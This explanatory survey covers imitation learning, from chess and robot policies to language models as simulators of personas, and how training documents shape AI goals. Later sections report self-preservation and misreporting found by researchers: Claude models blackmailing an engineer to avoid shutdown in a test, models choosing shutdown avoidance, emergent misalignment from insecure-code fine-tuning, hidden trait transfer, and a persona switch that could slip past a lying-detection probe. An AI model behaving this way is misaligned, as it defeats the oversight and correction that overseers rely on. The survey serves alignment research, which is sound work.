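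Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Transcendence* by training networks to predict the next move in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network saw only games between players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, and none received a reward for winning. The networks then played against the chess engine Stockfish to establish their own ratings. At low temperature, the networks limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. With a 200-point advantage, the second network would be expected to score about 76% against the best players in its training data.

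The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. *Transcendence* attributes this to less diverse data, which left fewer individual errors to cancel. Most of the benefit of low-temperature sampling came from a few positions where it made a good move much more likely. Copying a crowd can therefore produce a better player than any of its members, but only by combining abilities the crowd already has.

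A system can also learn by copying a teacher that searches ahead. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15 billion or so evaluations from the position alone. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the highest, without exploring any continuations.

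The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs on the site. These ratings aren't directly comparable because the groups of opponents differ, and people are more likely than programs to resign when they are losing. In a tournament among programs, the network also scored 2,299, about 400 points below Stockfish with its 50-millisecond limit. The network had learned much, but not all, of what search discovers. It copied evaluations instead of moves, so its training data contained Stockfish's judgement of every option as well as its choice.

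### Robots that learn from demonstrations

The largest robot policies are now trained on recordings from many tasks and machines. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, builds vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The company starts with a model trained on images and text, then trains it to reproduce recorded robot actions.

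In 2025 the company added RL. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, argue that a system that copies suffers from compounding errors and can at best match its demonstrations. The chess experiments show that such a system can do better than its demonstrations on some tasks, but combining demonstrations is harder with physical movements. If half the demonstrators pass a chair on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the chair. Experts can also correct a robot by taking over while it moves, but Amin and colleagues found that this is disruptive, that people do it inconsistently, and that it doesn't improve subtle qualities such as speed.

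Their robots therefore practised, losing one point per step and many more if an attempt failed, so fast successes scored highest. A second network learned to predict the score from each situation, and the system labelled an action "positive" if it turned out well enough compared with the prediction. The policy then learned to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, its designers set the label to "positive". The method uses reward to judge the data and imitation to train the policy, so it falls on the uncertain boundary between reward-based training and imitation.

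Adding practice to demonstrations more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final policies succeeded about 90% of the time or more on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In another test, the policy at first often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 practice attempts raised its success rate to 97% without any new demonstrations.

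*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) returned to imitation, training a single model on human demonstrations, failed attempts, and runs by the earlier RL-trained policies. People rated the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes. At run time, the designers request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast speed. The model matched the RL-trained specialists at espresso, laundry and box assembly, and achieved more successes per hour than they did at folding varied laundry and building boxes. Performance fell when Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training, so part of the model's skill came indirectly from reward.

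The labels also helped the model learn from poor data. Ai and colleagues divided laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of them, or on the full set. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, but it could decline without labels.

The model can also use its skills on unfamiliar robots. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a larger pair of robot arms for which they had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded shirts with those arms. The people who made the original recordings often tilted the gripper towards the cloth, but the model grasped from directly above, which suited the new arms better. In general, it succeeded on more than 90% of attempts at many familiar tasks and 60–80% of attempts at unfamiliar ones. The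 training data is so large that the researchers couldn't always be sure which tasks were new.

These results count against the strongest criticism of imitation. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) call current imitators "sophisticated memorisation machines" that replay actions without understanding the reasons for them. A system that only replayed actions would not have changed its grip. But Gavenski and colleagues are right that an average success rate can hide how quickly performance declines as conditions become less familiar, and the model was still noticeably less reliable on new tasks.

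By October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* had described commercial uses, including a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody on board. Customers improve their robots by collecting demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to decide what to record next. This resembles DAgger, where the learner's mistakes also determine what people teach it next. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, expects the field to settle on large-scale imitation followed by RL in simulation.

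### Which purpose did the copier learn?

A system that copies behaviour can reproduce purposeful actions, such as going round a chair, without making clear which purpose it has learned. Ordinary deliveries don't show whether the kitchen robot is aiming for the person or the table. Training on them can't distinguish between the two purposes either, because both produce the same recorded actions and so have the same loss. The robot might instead have learned only to do what people usually do in that kitchen.

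Ai and colleagues tested for the last possibility. In their recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When instructed to do the reverse, earlier models struggled and often followed the habit in the data, while the new model, π0.7, did much better. They also asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training it only on the opposite journey. The instruction influenced what the robot did but was not enough to overcome the habit, so a separate model had to generate pictures of what each stage should look like.

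The chess network had a different problem. Its individual moves were mostly excellent, but in completely winning positions it sometimes failed to progress towards checkmate, because many moves had an estimated winning chance of over 99% and it had no plan connecting one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the leading moves in these cases so that the network would finish the game.

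Designers can narrow the possibilities by recording situations where the candidate purposes lead to different actions. If the person sometimes sits on the sofa, and the demonstrators take the water there, a policy that always goes to the table will have a higher loss. The recordings still won't distinguish purposes that nobody thought to separate, such as bringing water to whoever is thirsty and bringing it to whoever asked.

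## Does learning to predict text produce agents with goals?

A base model learns much as a cloned robot policy does. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training lowers the same kind of loss. But its demonstrators are millions of writers with incompatible purposes, so it has no single purpose to copy. It can still write a character who pursues a goal, and if a program carries out the character's decisions, that goal has effects outside the text. Researchers disagree about whether such goals belong only to the character or partly to the model.

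### Why prediction requires a model of the writer

People's beliefs and goals shape what they write. The training text contains only their words, but a model that infers the beliefs and goals behind those words will predict the next ones better. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models do this to a limited extent, and that these inferences influence the text they generate.

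Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe both lists, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap. An author who believes both has a 1 in 8 chance of starting with three statements from list A, while an author who believes only A always does. After three statements from list A, the probability that the author believes only A is therefore 8/9, and the probability that the next statement comes from list A is 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or 94%. A model that ignored authorship would still predict 50% and have a higher loss.

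Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling their authors. Partway through an article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-believers, it wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since one article could contradict the next.

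Andreas also reviews similar findings in models trained on real text. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single artificial neuron's activity predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of new reviews. The writer's implied aims also affect what a model writes. On questions that people on the internet often get wrong, an early language model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the altered prompts gave away any of the answers. These results come from old models and cover narrow aspects of a writer's state of mind, but they show that a predictor can encode more knowledge than it expresses in a given voice.

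A trained model outputs only a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Each added token narrows down who could have written the text. In one of Andreas's examples, if the model happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, its next words have to suit an author who believes this, although few real authors do. The model can start without any particular character and acquire one as it writes.

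Suppose the kitchen robot's designers give a base model a story about a careful helper delivering water, add a description of what the cameras see, and have a program make the robot do whatever the model writes that the helper does next. If a chair is in the way, the most likely continuation is that the helper walks round it, so the robot does too. Nobody rewarded the model for delivering water. If the designers made the helper in the story spiteful, the robot might tip the water onto the floor, even with the model's weights unchanged.

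### Simulators and their characters

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, an influential essay published under that pseudonym, calls the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. The laws of physics apply equally to a person and a rock, and don't share the person's aims. Similarly, a language model can produce a scheming villain, the detective who catches the villain, and a weather report. The characters may have opposite goals, and they disappear when the scene ends. The model may even thwart a character because stories usually go that way, as when an ambitious villain makes a fatal mistake.

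Most discussions of RL treat the policy and the agent as the same thing, but in a simulator they can differ. janus proposes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limits of its own ability. Better prediction doesn't necessarily produce better agents, because a model also has to predict people who are confused, inconsistent or bad at getting what they want.

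As janus points out, ordinary text prediction doesn't train a model to have accurate prediction as a goal. An agent with that goal would have reasons to make future text more predictable and to avoid being switched off. But the training text is fixed and the model's output never affects it, so no update can favour output that makes later predictions easier. This argument doesn't apply to RL, where a model's output does affect its training.

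janus also considers "behavioural cloning" a misleading name for text prediction, because it suggests copying particular demonstrators. Most useful prompts never appeared in the training data. The model can combine familiar words and ideas into people and situations that nobody has written about.

### The persona selection model

The essay was mainly about base models like GPT-3, but most people now use models that have been trained further as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to these systems. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many personas while learning to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. The system's behaviour then depends largely on this character's traits, beliefs and aims. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant, favouring characters who would have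 given that response.

Some of their evidence concerns how training generalises. Researchers had found that training a model to put security flaws in code made it say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. Suppose that before this training there is a 90% chance that the Assistant is helpful, a 9% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. If a helpful Assistant would insert an unrequested flaw 0.1% of the time, a careless one 10% and a malicious one 50%, a single example of such a flaw changes the probabilities to about 6%, 60% and 34%. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might have supplied it, so the example would reveal little about which one the Assistant is. This fits the finding that the same code does not make a model broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly request the flaws.

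A sceptic could reply that the theory would have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so training on it might have produced a careless assistant. In the example above, carelessness remains more likely than malice, but malice becomes much more likely than before. Even so, the outcome depends on the starting numbers, and the theory would have stronger support if it had predicted such results in advance. A sceptic would find it harder to dismiss another result, in which models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

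The second type of evidence is humanlike behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this response.

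Researchers have also looked inside the models for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. However, some features appear only after assistant training, and features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret.

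Other behaviour is not humanlike. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Nonsensical strings of text can also make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model simulating the Assistant badly, much as a novelist who gets a fact wrong may give the mistake to an expert character. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any strange behaviour could count as a failed simulation.

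### Could some of the agency lie outside the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They compare several accounts, which differ in whether anything besides the Assistant is pursuing a goal. Each account predicts different observations.

| Picture | Agency outside the Assistant | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | None; the model runs characters as a computer runs programs | The Assistant's traits predict behaviour even in unfamiliar situations |
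| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona appears | Changes of persona serve an aim that none of the personas has |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The model itself, which wears the Assistant as a mask | One goal persists across personas and in text without any persona |
| Actor | Another humanlike persona that plays the Assistant | The Assistant's behaviour shifts to serve this other character's aims |
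| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | Events follow a plot, such as a hero's corruption, that the Assistant's traits would not predict |

A router could deceive people even if every character it selects is honest. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who would truthfully say he doesn't know, whenever someone asks about those Olympics. A probe that detects lying characters should detect the dishonest Alice but could miss the switch to Bob.

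Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of speaking as the Assistant. In the message, a coin toss decides between a task the model likes, such as a probability problem about dice, and one it dislikes, such as helping to poison a city's water. The model had to predict how the coin landed. In the dice example, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The preference held across many of the 50 variants, while the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability.

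The result is evidence against the view that an assistant is still purely a text predictor, but it has several possible explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices. A more decisive test would be to look for behaviour that serves an aim no character in the text has. If that behaviour continued in situations very different from training, it would favour a shoggoth over a router as the explanation, since a simple mechanism for choosing personas would probably generalise poorly.

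So far, behaviour outside conversations gives little support to the strongest version of the shoggoth picture. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. This could change if developers use much more reward training, because RL can produce capable agents from networks that have never learned any personas. However, Marks and colleagues had not noticed their explanatory model becoming less useful in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

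### Do text predictors plan ahead?

A character who pursues a goal over many steps must take early actions that prepare for later ones. A language model produces one token at a time, but it can still represent a later word before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this while writing rhyming couplets. After a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and the model wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. The researchers could also insert a plan for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

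Anthropic reinforces preferred responses when it trains assistants such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment can't show whether the planning came from text prediction or from reward. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models from four families, including base models and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with two rhymes, then added 1.5 times this difference to a model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. One model originally continued a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

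Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model, including the base models, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Text prediction alone therefore seems to be enough for some planning, although the effects were generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning.

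Researchers can sometimes predict a model's later words from its internal activity even if the model isn't planning, just as they can predict the output of a program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to write the later word and to prepare for that word. They asked models to introduce an animal into a story. In some models, they could often identify the animal with a probe before the sentence began. But when they replaced the internal activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the places in a model where rhyme information can be read from those where altering it changes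 the rhyme.

By this stricter standard, Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion weights, represented "accountant" and so wrote "an". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always wrote "a". When the larger models wrote couplets, changing their rhyme features produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not make that rhyme easier to reach. The main experiments used instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate the effect of text prediction either.

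The evidence for planning a whole line ahead is weaker in small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that changing the activity at the line break had no effect on the intended rhyme across 8,640 generated lines, and that the models chose the rhyme only as they wrote it. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last word carries the sound that the model has to match, so steering there may change the information the model uses later without changing a plan. Their missing-word test is better evidence of preparation, but Hanna and Ameisen's related test found little evidence of it in Qwen-3.

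Hanna and Ameisen suggest why text prediction may create only weak pressure to plan. During training, the model always continues from the real text. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it still continues from the correct "an". A model trained by RL on its own output must continue from its mistakes, which may make planning more valuable. Today's leading models are also much more capable than the open models in these experiments, which had at most 32 billion weights.

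### Is an imitator of an agent itself an agent?

Choosing words to reach a rhyme is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale. Alignment researchers disagree about whether goal-directed behaviour also arises on a larger scale, when a system learns to imitate a person who pursues goals in the world. One argument is that such a system must become goal-directed to cope with new situations. Suppose the person would use a ladder to reach a cup on a high shelf, but none of the recordings the system learned from shows a ladder. To predict what the person would do, the system seems to need to work out what the person wants and how to get it, which is the same computation the person performs. A system that can't do this is closer to a tool that repeats familiar actions.

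The chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations is a partial counterexample, since it played very well without searching but sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. An imitator may be able to make single decisions without the original computation but still need something like it for long sequences of decisions.

Even if the imitator performs the same computation as the person it copies, the goal may not be its own in the way it is the person's. Suppose the person the kitchen robot copies switches from bringing water to bringing tea. A robot that keeps learning from that person will switch too, so its aim looks more like "do what this person does" than "bring water". A robot with fixed weights will keep bringing water, unless it has also learned how the person decides what to bring. The claim that imitators are less goal-directed than the people they copy is therefore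 more convincing for systems that keep learning.

The difference between having goals and imitating a person who has them matters most for instrumental goals. An accurate imitator gathers resources when the person would, but has no further reason to gather them. People who become more capable get better at achieving their own aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only get better at predicting the same person. When it encounters a resource that appears nowhere in its training data, it could take the resource if it was confident the person would, and otherwise ask. Ordinary imitation learning doesn't include asking when unsure, so the system has to extrapolate somehow. It might take the resource, leave it alone or destroy it, even if the person would have done something else.

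## Can goals be put into a model through the documents it is trained on?

The kitchen robot's designers could make a base model act like a careful helper by putting a story about one in its prompt. They could also put thousands of such stories in its training text, so that the model already predicts careful behavior from a robot when given the prompt. Documents about how an AI thinks and acts can change what a model does when it plays that AI, without anyone scoring its actions. The effect can be large, but later training can easily override it. Training text can also give a model traits that nobody intended.

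Suppose 100 passages in the training text describe what a household robot does when someone tells it to switch off, and the robot obeys in 60 of them. If nothing else in the passages hints at the outcome, the model's loss is lowest when it gives obedience a probability of 60%. If the designers add 300 passages in which the robot obeys, the best prediction rises to 360 out of 400, or 90%. When a program later prompts the model to act as a household robot and carries out whatever it writes, this prediction becomes an action. Under the persona selection model, the added documents change the range of characters from which later training selects the Assistant. However, the model might learn only how such stories go, without applying them to its own decisions, so the method needs testing.

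### Stories about good and bad AI

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage of text prediction, midtraining continues it on a smaller selection of documents, and post-training turns the result into an assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data that differed mainly in its discussion of AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented news articles, research papers and science fiction about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

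The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios.

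| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in scenarios that no document had covered, but the bad examples did harm only in scenarios the documents covered. Adding good examples also helped more than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about such dilemmas has not learned what is at stake in them. A choice between two written options shows what a small model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a more capable model would do during a long task.

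All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training discouraged.

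These documents describe AIs from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead inserted short first-person reflections, written in the assistant's voice, into about 10% of the training documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a constitution (a written statement of values). The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. A special marker introduced each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation. The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

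Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model that had read reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model that had read none. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the other model ranked learning and creativity highest. For smaller models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap in risky choices was only about 2 points. The benefit may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

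In further comparisons at the smaller size, replacing the reflections with third-person versions or plain summaries left the models little better at following the constitution than an ordinary one, so the assistant's voice mattered as well as the information. At the larger size, the improvement on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning with conversations written in the same style as the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this fine-tuning persona binding, because it attaches the character from pretraining to the assistant. They also removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article 21% as often as usual, on average, while an ordinary model never did.

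The two groups disagree about when to add the documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding theirs at the end of base-model training. After post-training, a model trained this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for one trained on such documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections only in midtraining made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, but did not improve their choices in the dilemmas. One possible reason is that the invented stories resembled the test scenarios, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web text, so models had to generalise further from them.

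### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which used almost only ordinary chats. They think that when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

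They therefore trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that act admirably, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. Training on these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though they were not specifically about blackmail. Many of the stories described the character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions, so that the model could learn why the character behaved well.

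Another experiment isolated the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. With new examples in which the AI also discussed its values when refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much larger set, of 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

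The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which is quite different from the test. Three million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The quality of the answers mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. A judge model had filtered the examples of temptation, so training on them resembles imitating successful attempts. The stories, by contrast, involved no actions by the model that could be judged.

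Training on the advice data improved results on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour, but training on near-copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has not fully adopted the character.

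Documents can also determine which goal a model learns from examples that fit more than one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading jobs to crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out the work, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of an open-weight model with about 110 billion weights on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

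Descriptions worked less well for rules the model had not seen in its fine-tuning examples. When those examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. In a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

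Training a model on documents can make later fine-tuning more effective. Anthropic first trained models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing how they should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, these models misbehaved less than models given only the fine-tuning.

### When examples teach more than intended

A small set of examples can also change a model's whole character by accident. The insecure-code result that Marks and colleagues cite is an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and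 colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The fine-tuning used no reward and only taught the model to reproduce the given answers.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to find the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, which fits the persona selection model.

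The effect also occurs outside programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They also used RL to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, so the same unwanted generalisation can occur with or without reward.

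The effect is stronger in some models than in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and scores on a general test of misalignment by 13.4. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects in the original experiments were strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised in code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, with the effect concentrated in the largest.

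The effect is also easy to suppress, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt told it to format its answers like Python code. When they instead trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%.

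The control trained on legitimate requests also produced some misaligned answers. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o showed much less of this effect, at 0.3%.

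In these experiments, a person reading the training data could at least see that something was wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats or replies "Purrfect!"

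*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and ruled out the fine-tuning procedure as the source of the preference. But the effect isn't reliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

A student can also pick up more hidden traits when fine-tuning is limited in how much it can change the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was typically absent when they adjusted all of a model's weights. It could be strong when they penalised large changes or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions. Taking on the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to match its numbers than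 learning the numbers separately.

Models can therefore misgeneralise even when they are trained without reward. In CoinRun, getting the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward in training. Similarly, "write flawed code" and "be an assistant who harms users" both predict the insecure answers, so the training loss can't ensure that the model learns only to write flawed code.

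### What survives later training

Developers usually follow text prediction with RL, which could strengthen, weaken or replace what a model learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by applying RL to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage in alignment throughout and continued to improve. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

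In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test of the stories from Tice and colleagues, using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the copy trained on good AI still behaved best and the copy trained on bad AI worst, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier work.

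In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI usually scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make a model more sensitive to the subject. The experiment tested only one kind of document, so it doesn't show that the effects of the broader material Kutasov and colleagues used would fade too.

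Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested whether their results survive RL. Minder and colleagues did fine-tune their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of every model, although those trained on reflections from the start remained the best aligned. Resistance to jailbreaks weakened more. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

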